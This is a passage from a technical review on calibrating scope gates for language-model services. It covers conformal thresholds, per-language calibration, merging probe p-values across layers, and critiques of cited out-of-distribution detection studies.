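*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of using only valid examples further. Its detector for harmful prompts is trained only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them from general instruction datasets. The detector doesn't need the language model's hidden states, because it gets its vectors from three separate text encoders, small models that each turn a text into one vector. A company with text-only access to a language model could therefore run it.

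The detector computes four features from each encoder's vectors. For the first two, it draws a neighbourhood around every safe reference prompt and checks whether any of them contain the new prompt, and how many do. For the other two, it draws a neighbourhood around the new prompt, just large enough to include its nearest other test prompts, and checks whether any reference prompts fall inside, and how many do. The three encoders give 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted to the same 12 numbers for safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's numbers are.

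On the OffensEval benchmark of offensive language, at a threshold that caught 95% of offensive texts, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, while the best of the other methods flagged 52%. The detector did much worse on the subtler material in BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, where its better version flagged 78% of safe prompts at the same detection rate.

The low error rates also depend on having a batch of test prompts, which the last two features require. With only the first two features, the detector flagged roughly 20% to 35% of safe prompts, compared with under 2% with all four in the same experiment. A gate that decides on requests one by one has no such batch. Even if it did, each score would depend on other users' requests, so the score would not be fixed before calibration and the false-rejection bound would not apply. An operator could instead compare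 each new request with a stored batch, but would need to test whether the error rates stay low.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried simple distances on the encoders' vectors, which worked poorly. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.73 on OffensEval and 0.27 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, which it usually ranked as more typical than safe prompts. Both datasets test for harm, which is a different boundary from scope. Nearly every method was almost perfect when the acceptable requests were mathematics problems and the rest were about subjects like philosophy or cooking. When the safe and harmful examples were nearly identical in wording, every method performed close to chance.

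Li and colleagues didn't include this detector in their comparison, so it is unclear how it would do on requests like those in P3 and P4.

### Deciding between a trained probe and a distance

A trained linear probe is the better choice when the operator has out-of-scope examples like the requests the service receives. This matters most when the in-scope and out-of-scope subjects are closely related, such as card payments and mortgages. Logs from an existing chatbot are the best source of these examples. Chipotle, for instance, could have used the programming requests that its chatbot Pepper had already received.

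A distance works better when the operator has no realistic out-of-scope examples, or when valid requests are narrow and uniform and anything else will look very different. It works poorly for a service whose valid requests vary widely in wording or format, unless the in-scope data cover that variety.

If neither does well enough, a language model could judge the difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

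In most cases the operator will have some out-of-scope examples and be unsure how realistic they are. A second out-of-scope source can then decide the matter:

1. Collect the second source in a different way from the first. If staff wrote the first set, take the second from logs or a public dataset. Keep it out of both probe training and layer selection.
2. Set a provisional threshold for each candidate score at the target false-rejection rate. Use in-scope requests reserved for this purpose, and leave the calibration set untouched.
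3. Compare how much of the second source each candidate rejects. AUROC alone can mislead: on P2, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the linear probe, yet its calibrated gate accepted almost every out-of-scope request.
4. Run some unusual but valid requests through each candidate, such as paraphrases and messages with many typing errors, and count how many it rejects.
5. Freeze the winner and calibrate it. The second source has now influenced the design, so the operator needs fresh out-of-scope requests to estimate how many the finished gate will catch.

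An operator with several sources can leave out each one in turn, as Fomin did, and look at the worst result as well as the average.

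## Setting the rejection threshold

With the layer and the probe frozen, the operator can set the threshold τ. The procedure takes a few lines of code:

1. Score all M calibration requests with the frozen probe.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k, which is (1 − ε)(M + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
4. Set τ to the k-th score in the sorted list. If k is larger than M, there are too few calibration requests for this target, and the gate has to accept everything.
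5. Reject any new request that scores above τ.

For M = 500 and ε = 0.05, (1 − ε)(M + 1) is 475.95, which rounds up to k = 476. The 476th-lowest score is the 25th-highest. By the rank argument, a new in-scope request scores above it with probability at most 25/501, or 4.99%.

Skipping the "+ 1" and taking the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, which is the 475th of 500, gives a bound of 26/501, or 5.19%, which exceeds the 5% target. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that this shortcut can exceed the target by up to 1/(M + 1), while the corrected position keeps the average rate at or below it. Percentile functions in common software may also interpolate between neighbouring scores, so picking the k-th score directly is safer.

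Li and colleagues state a bound of ε + 1/(M + 1) for SCOPE, where M is the number of calibration requests. At ε = 5%, the bound is 5.2% with 500 calibration requests and 6.0% with 100. It is correct but looser than necessary, because they say they use the standard conformal threshold, for which ε alone is a valid bound.

### The guarantee for one calibration set

The marginal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Most operators draw one set, calibrate once and keep the threshold for months, so they need to know how far their own gate's error rate could be from that average.

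Ideally, exactly 5% of all in-scope traffic would score above the threshold, but the operator doesn't know what score that is. Out of 500 calibration requests, about 25 should score above this ideal threshold, but the actual number could be 18 or 33 by chance. If it is 18, a threshold set at the 25th highest score will be below the ideal one, and the gate will reject more than 5% of in-scope requests for as long as that threshold is in use.

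*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that if the requests are independent and no scores tie, the true false-rejection rate of the finished gate follows a Beta(M + 1 − k, k) distribution. Its mean is r = (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1) and its standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)/(M + 2)). For M = 500, this is Beta(25, 476), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

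| M | k | Position from the top | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of a true rate above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 5th | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% | 16% |
| 500 | 476 | 25th | 5.0% | 1.0 point | 3.5% to 6.7% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 4,751 | 250th | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 4.5% to 5.5% | Close to zero |

With 500 calibration requests, about one operator in 36 will, by chance alone, get a gate that rejects more than 7% of valid requests. With 5,000 calibration requests, a rate of 7% would almost certainly indicate a fault, such as a calibration set that doesn't match the live traffic.

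With a larger calibration set, the true rate usually exceeds 5% by a smaller amount, but it does not do so less often. The chance that it exceeds 5% is 44% with 100 requests, 47% with 500 and 49% with 5,000.

A stricter target needs more calibration data to reach the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues point out that the relative spread depends on M times ε, which is roughly the number of calibration scores above the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs about 2,500 calibration requests to match the relative precision of a 5% target with 500. Even with 1,600 requests, a gate with a 1% target has about a 3% chance of a true rate above 1.5%.

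The rank argument needs only exchangeability to give the marginal guarantee, but the Beta calculation behind the spread in the table also requires independent requests, which is another reason to take only one from each conversation. Ties are less of a concern because they can only make the gate reject fewer requests. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the Beta distribution still holds as a worst case when scores are tied.

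### Choosing a stricter position

The operator can ask for a calibration-conditional guarantee, under which the gate's true false-rejection rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The only change to the procedure is that the threshold is taken from a higher position in the sorted list.

Suppose M = 500, ε = 5% and δ = 10%. If the operator uses the j-th highest score as the threshold, the true rate exceeds 5% only when fewer than j calibration requests score above the ideal threshold. That number follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials and a 5% probability for each. The chance that it is less than j is 47% for j = 25, 13% for j = 20 and 8.6% for j = 19. The 19th highest score is therefore the lowest threshold that meets the 10% limit, and k rises from 476 to 482.

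*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives a binary search for this position. Each step tests the middle of the remaining range, using the Beta distribution to compute the false-alarm rate that the detector would exceed with probability δ. If this rate is above the target, the search continues among the stricter positions, and otherwise among the looser ones, until only two neighbours remain. The search uses M, ε and δ but none of the scores, so the operator can choose the position before collecting any data.

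The stricter gate rejects 3.8% of valid requests on average, down from 5.0%. The adjustment is much larger when the calibration set is small. With 100 requests, the operator has to use the second highest score as the threshold, and the average falls to 2.0%. With 5,000, the 230th highest is enough, and the average is 4.6%. A 5% target also requires at least 45 calibration requests, up from 19, because with fewer, even the highest score isn't strict enough.

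Bates and colleagues also offer a more conservative adjustment that covers every possible threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. An operator needs this adjustment when choosing ε after looking at the calibration scores, but the position search is enough for a single target fixed in advance.

The stricter threshold also reduces detection somewhat, because the gate now accepts out-of-scope requests that score between the old threshold and the new one. The loss is close to zero when in-scope and out-of-scope scores are far apart, but can be large when many out-of-scope requests score just above the old threshold. Li and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied ε, with smaller targets leading to fewer rejections of out-of-scope requests.

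Bates and colleagues measured the loss on several standard outlier-detection datasets. With the adjusted p-values, the average share of outliers caught fell from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% on a dataset of digits, but stayed at 98% on the Shuttle dataset. The loss would probably be smaller for a gate, because the researchers used the adjustment that covers all thresholds and limited the share of false alarms among flagged cases, which is a different target. An operator can measure the loss directly by applying both thresholds to the out-of-scope development requests.

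The adjustment makes most sense when 5% is a firm limit, such as one in a contract, and the calibration set has only a few hundred requests. If 5% is just a working target, the ordinary position is fine, and more calibration data will help more than a stricter threshold. With 5,000 calibration requests, the two positions are so close that the choice rarely matters.

### Comparison with tuned thresholds

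The usual alternative is to tune the threshold on a development set. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how many out-of-scope requests the gate would catch and how many valid ones it would reject at each threshold. The developer picks a point on the curve that looks good and uses its threshold. Li and colleagues compared this method with conformal calibration at a 5% target.

| In-scope data | Conformal: valid requests rejected | Conformal: out-of-scope rejected | ROC-tuned: valid requests rejected | ROC-tuned: out-of-scope rejected |
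|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 4.5% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% |
| SST-2 | 4.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.4% |
| CLINC150 banking | 8.6% | 100% | 0% | 94.3% |
| CLINC150 travel | 1.1% | 100% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Banking77 | 1.4% | 94.5% | 1.4% | 94.9% |

Li and colleagues are right that the tuned thresholds have no guarantee and give up some detection, but many companies would still prefer them. On CLINC150 banking, the tuned threshold rejected no valid requests and 94% of out-of-scope requests, while the conformal threshold rejected one valid request in twelve.

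The conformal gate was also stricter than necessary on the first four datasets. It caught every out-of-scope request, so a higher threshold might have accepted more valid requests without letting any out-of-scope ones through. With a 5% target, the gate rejects about 5% of valid traffic even when the two groups barely overlap. If the development data separate the groups this cleanly, the operator should choose a smaller ε before calibrating, provided the calibration set is large enough to support it.

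In the Banking77 row, the threshold rejects only 1.4% of valid requests. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's detector comparison, which reports an 18% false-rejection rate for catching almost the same share of out-of-scope requests. The two experiments may have used different out-of-scope questions.

### Can chance explain the 8.6%?

The measured rate on CLINC150 banking is well above the 5% target. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that chance affects such a measurement twice. The calibration set determines the gate's true rate, and the finite test set adds error to the measurement of that rate.

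Li and colleagues usually make the test set twice as large as the calibration set. With 100 calibration requests and 200 test requests, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and a result of 8.6% or more occurs roughly one time in ten. With 500 calibration requests and 1,000 test requests, the standard deviation is 1.2 points, and such a result occurs about one time in 200. The table covers five datasets, so the chance that at least one of them reaches 8.6% is several times higher.

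The paper doesn't give the sample sizes for this comparison, but they may have been small. The reported false-rejection rate of 0.0857 equals 6 out of 70, and the detection rate of 0.9429 in the same row equals 66 out of 70. If the test sets were that small, chance is a reasonable explanation for the false-rejection rate, and the very low rates on CLINC150 travel and Banking77 would also be unsurprising.

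Chance is a weaker explanation if the figures are averages over five random splits, as in much of the paper. Averaging would reduce the standard deviation in the smaller example from 2.6 to about 1.2 points, making 8.6% three standard deviations too high. The extra 1/(M + 1) in SCOPE's stated bound is too small to explain the gap, since it adds only one point with 100 calibration requests. Small samples are the most likely cause, but the paper doesn't report enough to confirm this.

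### Evidence from phishing filters

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on email. They aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages, calibrated on 2,000 of them and tested on 3,911 others. The scores came from BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for the probability that an email was phishing.

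| Scorer | Tuned: legitimate flagged | Tuned: phishing and spam caught | Conformal: legitimate flagged | Conformal: phishing and spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target every time, but with GPT-4o the filter missed almost half of the bad emails because many scores were tied. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores and Claude eleven, so thousands of emails shared the same value. A threshold can't split a group of tied emails, and the conformal rule leaves the whole group unflagged if flagging it would exceed the limit. When Bista and colleagues averaged three varied GPT-4o answers per email, they got 105 different scores, and the filter caught 73% of the bad emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones.

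The tuned threshold for Claude missed its target by too much for sampling error to explain. With 1,705 legitimate emails in the tuning set, sampling error would have a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a point. The tuned rule may have flagged a whole block of emails with tied scores that it should have left alone, in which case more careful tuning would have closed much of the gap. BERT's scores took 1,176 different values, and the two methods gave nearly the same result for BERT.

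A linear probe usually gives almost every request a different score, so BERT is the closer comparison. Ties become a problem if the operator rounds the scores or asks a language model to rate requests from one to ten.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A threshold that rejects 5% of valid requests overall can reject a much larger share of valid Hindi requests, even when the calibration set includes Hindi requests in their usual proportion. If the probe was trained on few Hindi requests, it may give valid ones high scores simply because they differ from its training data.

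Nobody seems to have measured how the false-alarm rate of a scope gate on hidden states varies by language, but related systems show large gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports on a harmful-content filter whose false-alarm rate was well above the English rate in every other language group. The multilingual average was 24% for the smaller version and 19% for the larger one.

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) studied a classifier that sorts news articles in 16 African languages by topic. It lists the plausible topics for each article and passes the article to a person unless the list contains exactly one topic. They calibrated one threshold on all the languages together so that the list would omit the correct topic at most 10% of the time. The overall omission rate was on target, but the rate for Somali was 22.5%.

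The remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk proves that the marginal guarantee then holds within each group. The operator sorts the calibration requests by language, runs the five-step procedure on each set with the same probe, and compares each new request with the threshold for its language. In Vangala and Vangala's test, separate thresholds brought the error rate for every language to between 9% and 11%.

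With this improvement, the system had to pass 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%, because the classifier was less accurate in Somali and the new threshold could only make it more cautious. In a scope gate, a separate threshold for Hindi would accept more valid requests, but also more out-of-scope ones. Anyone who wanted free programming help could then try asking in Hindi. Better training data would address the underlying problem, which is the probe's lower accuracy in Hindi.

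*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found a similar trade-off on requests to a virtual assistant in 51 languages. A shared threshold missed its accuracy target in 16 languages. Separate thresholds, each calibrated on 75 requests, met the target on average, but they widened the gap between English and the worst language in the share of requests narrowed to a single answer from 30 to 51 percentage points.

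Each group needs as much calibration data as a whole service. Vangala and Vangala consider 100 to 200 labelled examples per language enough. Across repeated splits, the standard deviation of their error rates was 6 percentage points with 20 examples, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200, which is what the Beta distribution predicts for a 10% target. At a 5% target, a group with 100 requests has the spread in the first row of the table above, so its true rate could easily be 2% or 9%. About 200 per group is a more sensible minimum.

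A random sample may contain few requests from a small group. If 4% of a bank's customers write in Hindi, the bank would have to label about 5,000 random requests to find 200 in Hindi. If it sets a separate threshold for each group, it can collect Hindi requests deliberately, because each group's sample only has to represent that group. The requests must still come from live traffic. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated on one official part of a tweet dataset and tested on another, the error rate for Moroccan Arabic was 20%, compared with 10% when they split the same data randomly.

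The gate also needs a group label for each request. A language detector will make mistakes, particularly on short messages and less common languages. The operator should use the detector's labels for the calibration requests too. The guarantee for Hindi, for example, then covers valid requests that the detector labels as Hindi, which may differ from valid requests written in Hindi.

If the operator wants the stricter guarantee to hold for several groups at once, it has to split the allowed chance of failure, δ, among them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five languages and δ = 10%, each language gets 2%. A language with 500 calibration requests then uses its 16th highest score, and its average false-rejection rate falls to 3.2%.

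Dividing users into smaller groups soon leaves too little data in each. A bank could start with separate thresholds for each language, and perhaps each channel, such as app or website. It could measure false rejections for other groups without giving them their own thresholds. If one of those groups has a false rejection rate well above 5% on a few hundred test requests, it should get its own threshold or more examples in the probe's training data.

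## Using several probes on one request

An operator might want more than one probe because different probes miss different requests. In P2, at a 5% target, Li and colleagues' linear probe rejected 40% of the out-of-scope requests and Mahalanobis distance rejected almost none. In P4, the linear probe rejected 4% and Mahalanobis distance 18%. Probes at different layers can also miss different inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a network trained on everyday photographs. Distance scores at three of its layers detected images from three unfamiliar datasets but missed most photographs of house numbers, which the score at another layer detected better.

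If three probes are each calibrated to a 5% false-rejection rate and a request is rejected whenever any of them fires, the overall false-rejection rate can reach 15%, but only if no two probes falsely reject the same request. The overall rate is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if the probes' errors are independent, and 5% if they always coincide.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* that the problem grows with the number of layers. For 32 independent probes, the combined rate would be 81%. The real figure would probably be lower, because each layer of a model builds on the one below and so the layers are not independent, but the operator can't assume that it is low enough.

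To keep the total at 5%, the operator can merge the probes' p-values, combine their scores before calibration, or divide the 5% among the layers.

### Merging the p-values

Each probe gives the request a conformal p-value, and a merging rule combines these into a single p-value. The merged p-value must be valid however the individual p-values depend on one another, since they all come from the same request and usually the same calibration set.

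Rejecting requests based on a plain average of the probes' p-values can produce more false rejections than intended. Suppose there are two p-values, and the second equals 0.10 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.10, and otherwise equals the first. Each is a valid p-value by itself. But their average is exactly 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.10, which happens for 10% of valid requests. A gate that rejects at an average of 0.05 or less would then have twice the intended false-rejection rate.

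Multiplying the average by 2 solves this, and no smaller factor works in general. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, extend the idea to other kinds of average, each with its own multiplier. For K p-values, the main rules are:

- **Bonferroni:** K times the smallest p-value.
- **Arithmetic:** 2 times the ordinary mean.
- **Geometric:** e, about 2.718, times the K-th root of the product.
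- **Harmonic:** a constant that depends on K, times the harmonic mean, which is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals.

For the p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, Bonferroni multiplies the smallest by three, which gives 0.06. The arithmetic mean is 0.12, and doubling it gives 0.24. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.00024, or 0.062, and multiplying it by e gives 0.17. The harmonic mean is 3/(50 + 25 + 3.33), or 0.038, and multiplying it by 2.746, the constant for three p-values, gives 0.105.

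The table adds two other sets of p-values for comparison.

| Rule | 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Arithmetic | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.673 |
| Geometric | 0.169 | 0.054 | 0.364 |
| Harmonic | 0.105 | 0.055 | 0.079 |

In the first column, two of the three probes would reject the request at 5% if used alone, but every merging rule accepts it. The rules are more conservative because their guarantee must hold under the worst possible dependence among the probes. In the second column, only the arithmetic rule rejects, and in the third, only Bonferroni does.

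Bonferroni suits probes that specialise in different kinds of request because, with three probes and a 5% target, one p-value below 0.0167 is enough for a rejection. The arithmetic rule suits probes that tend to agree. In the same setting, it rejects only if the p-values add up to at most 0.075, so a high p-value from one probe can prevent a rejection.

Merging also requires more calibration data. With M calibration requests, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a single probe needs at least 19 requests for a 5% target. With three probes, Bonferroni needs at least 59 and the arithmetic rule needs at least 39.

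*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists less conservative versions that use a random number. One replaces the arithmetic rule's factor of 2 with 2/(2 − U), where U is drawn between 0 and 1. This keeps the multiplier between 1 and 2, but the gate can then make different decisions on the same request, as with random tie-breaking.

### The harmonic constant

The harmonic constant is easy to get wrong. Vovk and Wang show that it approaches the natural logarithm of K as K grows, but the approach is very slow, and ln K is too small for any practical number of probes. For K = 3, the exact constant comes from solving

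y² = 3((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y)

for positive y, which gives y ≈ 1.817. The constant is then (y + 3)² / (3(y + 1)), or about 2.746. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) gives an equivalent formula.

Vovk and Wang's table lists 2.499 for K = 3, which is the constant divided by ln 3, although the heading suggests it is the constant itself. Their advice to use 2 ln K for ten or more p-values fits this reading, since the table's entry for ten is 1.98. An operator who doesn't want to solve the equation can use e ln K, which is 2.99 for three probes and always safe.

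In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta and colleagues give the constant as ln K, where K is the number of probes. For three probes the constant is 1.099, and the p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 would combine to 0.042, so a gate with a 5% target would reject the request. In the worst case, that gate would reject 12.5% of valid requests.

### Combining the scores before calibration

An operator who controls all the probes can avoid these corrections. The conformal bound holds for any score fixed in advance, and a number computed from three layers is still a score. The procedure is:

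1. Run every probe on a reference set of in-scope requests that are not in the calibration set.
2. Convert each probe's score for a new request to a rank within that probe's reference scores. This stops a probe with large numbers from dominating the others.
3. Combine the ranks with a fixed rule, such as their average or the highest of them.
4. Compute the combined score for all M calibration requests and set one threshold in the usual way.

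Taking the highest rank gives a gate that, much like the naive rule, rejects a request when any probe's score for it ranks high enough. Unlike in the naive rule, calibration adjusts the common cut-off to how much the probes' mistakes overlap. Each probe can reject about 5% of valid requests if the mistakes always coincide, and about 1.7% if they are independent. The Bonferroni limit is based on the worst case, so it is 1.67% per probe however much the mistakes overlap. The minimum calibration set for a 5% target also stays at 19 requests.

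The reference set must be separate from the calibration set. Otherwise, the calibration requests would help define their own ranks but a new request would not, so it would no longer be exchangeable with them.

Reehorst and Schniter tested this approach on image detectors with 24 scores each. One of their rules was Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. Fisher's method normally assumes independent p-values, but that doesn't matter if the result is used only as a score to be calibrated. With one set of photographs as the familiar images, Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 0.967, while using only the smallest p-value gave 0.955. Another rule, which squares the unusual scores and gives little weight to normal ones, reached 0.968.

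In the same setting, adding more types of score raised the average detection rate from 82.6% to 86.2% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but detection on the hardest of the four unfamiliar datasets fell from 57.6% to 54.3%.

The choice of rule can also affect which unfamiliar inputs the gate catches. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, two independent scores follow a standard normal distribution for valid inputs, and an unfamiliar input raises the first score and lowers the second by one standard deviation each. The sum of the scores then has the same distribution as for valid inputs, so a gate that uses the sum at a 5% target catches only 5% of these unfamiliar inputs. Testing each score separately at 2.5% would catch about 17%. If the unfamiliar inputs raised both scores instead, the sum would catch 41% and the separate tests 31%.

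For most operators, joint calibration is the best of the three designs. They can compare a few combining rules on development data, with the best single probe as a baseline, and calibrate whichever performs best. Merging p-values makes more sense when the probes come from different teams or have different calibration sets, so that no single set of requests has scores from every probe.

### Stopping at the first rejection

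Dividing the 5% among the layers lets the gate reject a request partway through the first pass. The gate checks the probes in layer order and stops at the first rejection. Suppose the operator allows false-rejection rates of 1%, 2% and 2% at three successive layers. With 500 calibration requests, all 500 used at each layer, the thresholds are the 5th, 10th and 10th highest scores at those layers. The gate then rejects a valid request with probability at most 5/501 + 10/501 + 10/501, or 4.99%.

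The operator has to fix the budgets before calibration. A small first budget makes sense if the earliest probe is the weakest, but smaller budgets need more calibration requests. A 1% budget, for example, needs at least 99.

Adding up the layers' error budgets is as conservative as a Bonferroni correction, because it allows for the case where no two layers make a mistake on the same request. Joint calibration can remove this excess caution without giving up early stopping. If the combined score is the highest rank across the layers, it exceeds the shared threshold exactly when at least one layer's rank does, so the gate can still check the layers in order and stop at the first one whose rank is above the threshold.

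The savings are modest. With probes at layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model, a rejection at layer 8 skips three quarters of the first pass, or about 7 of the 9.6 milliseconds in Li and colleagues' timing test. Early rejection saves nothing on valid requests, because the model has to run all its layers to answer them.

Suppose a tenth of the traffic is out of scope and the gate rejects half of that at layer 8. The average saving is then 3.75% of a first pass per request. At the 1.5% overhead per probe from the same test, three probes could add about 4.5%, which is more than early stopping saves. Early stopping compares better with the overhead on long documents, because the first pass takes longer while a probe on the last token takes the same time. The serving software must also be able to drop a request midway through a batch, or skipping layers won't free any computing time.

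Neither Li and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested budgets of this kind, so it is unclear how many out-of-scope requests an early layer would catch.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) combined p-values from all layers with Fisher's method and described how to recalibrate the result on held-out images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their detector caught 96.4% of unfamiliar images on average, versus 64.7% for the best of three versions that used a single point near the end of the network. Magesh and colleagues merged up to 11 scores with a stricter procedure related to Bonferroni and proved a calibration-conditional guarantee. In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) used twice the arithmetic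 mean of the layers' p-values because they expected those p-values to depend strongly on one another.

### Polysemantic Dropout

Gupta and colleagues brought layer-wise merging to language models. Their method relies on the idea that models store information redundantly, with each concept spread over many neurons and each neuron involved in many concepts. They expected a specialised model to have more of this redundancy for questions in its own field, so that switching off a few neurons would be less likely to change its answer when the question is in scope.

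They call the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the answer the dropout tolerance. The score is one minus this fraction, so a fragile answer gets a high score. For each request, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes its normal answer.
2. At the chosen layer, the method lists the 30 neurons that were most active at the answer's last token.
3. It switches off five of them, has the model answer again, and asks GPT-4o mini whether the meaning has changed.
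4. If not, it switches off five more and repeats, up to all 30.
5. It converts the resulting score to a conformal p-value.

The method repeats steps 2 to 5 at layers 7, 15 and 22, chosen to represent early, middle and late processing. It then merges the three p-values with the arithmetic rule.

The tests used two medical models built on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The out-of-scope questions came from COVID-QA, a set of questions about scientific articles on COVID-19, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Gupta and colleagues removed the eye questions from MedMCQA when testing EYE-LLaMA. The table gives the AUROCs.

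| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, raw score | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Layer 7, p-value | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Three layers, majority vote | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Three layers, Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Three layers, harmonic | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Three layers, geometric | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
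| Three layers, arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Merging p-values with the arithmetic rule improved on the layer 7 p-value by 6 to 8 points for EYE-LLaMA and 2 points for MentaLLaMA. For EYE-LLaMA, merging with the Bonferroni rule did worse than using layer 7 alone.

Question format may explain part of the results. Of the eye questions whose answers changed after ten or fewer neurons were switched off, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only when the limit was raised to 50. MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, so the score may reflect their format as well as their subject.

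Gupta and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate at targets up to 50%. EYE-LLaMA stayed within every target, but MentaLLaMA exceeded the higher ones. The researchers attributed this to calibration data that did not represent the model's field well enough. Another possible cause is that their published algorithm compares the plain average with the target, omitting the factor of 2 that they specify in the text. If their code did the same, the guarantee would not apply.

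### Problems with using it as a gate

The first difficulty is that three layers with up to six reruns each can require as many as 18 extra answers per request, plus 18 calls to GPT-4o mini.

Some requests also have no p-value at one or more layers, because the answer never changes. For EYE-LLaMA on its own calibration questions, this happened 9% of the time at layer 7, 26% at layer 15 and 44% at layer 22. The method leaves out those layers and merges the p-values from the rest. If no layer has a p-value, the method accepts the request. This happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's queries.

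Leaving out layers undermines the guarantee. The merging rules require each p-value to be reliable across all valid requests, but it may not be reliable among those for which the other layers are missing. A simple fix is to assign an unchanged answer a p-value of 1, the least suspicious value possible. The bound would then hold, but the arithmetic rule would accept every request whose answer is unchanged at even one layer, since the merged p-value would be at least 0.67.

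Tied scores cause a related problem, because the score can take only six values at each layer. The most suspicious value means that the answer changed after five neurons. Its p-value is at least the share of calibration answers that also changed after five neurons, so if that share is above 5%, the layer cannot produce a p-value of 5% or less. Gupta and colleagues don't report the share, but in one test at layer 15, 59% of answers to eye questions changed within ten neurons. A gate with a 5% target might therefore reject very little, and the AUROCs would not show this.

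The strangest result is that converting the raw score to a p-value raised the AUROC at layer 7 from 0.53 to 0.77. The conversion keeps requests in the same order except where it creates ties, so the AUROC should barely change. Yet it rose for both models, on both datasets and at all three layers. The raw-score and p-value versions may have handled unchanged answers differently, but the paper doesn't mention this.

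The paper's headline AUROC improvement of up to 37% matches the gap between EYE-LLaMA's merged result of 0.91 and its raw layer 7 score of 0.54, so most of it comes from the unexplained jump. The gain of 2 to 8 points over a single p-value is a better estimate of what merging adds. It is unknown whether linear probes at the same three layers would gain as much, but they would need only one pass through the model.

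## Measuring how many out-of-scope requests get through

Adding probes may help a gate catch more out-of-scope requests, but we can't tell from calibration on valid requests how many still get through. Once a gate is fixed, a new kind of out-of-scope request could score below its threshold every time. The gate would accept all of these requests, and its bound on false rejection would stay the same. A gate with a valid 5% bound on false rejection can therefore have any false-acceptance rate from 0% to 100%, depending on what people send.

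### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any method could learn from in-scope examples alone to reject unfamiliar inputs. They required that, as the number of examples grows, the method's error approach the lowest that any available rule could achieve, for every combination of in-scope and out-of-scope traffic under consideration.

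Overlap between in-scope and out-of-scope requests can make this impossible. For example, "and the other one?" is in scope after a question about a bank card and out of scope after a request for Python code, but a gate that reads only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases. Whether it should accept the message depends on how common each case is, and in-scope examples don't show how common the out-of-scope case is.

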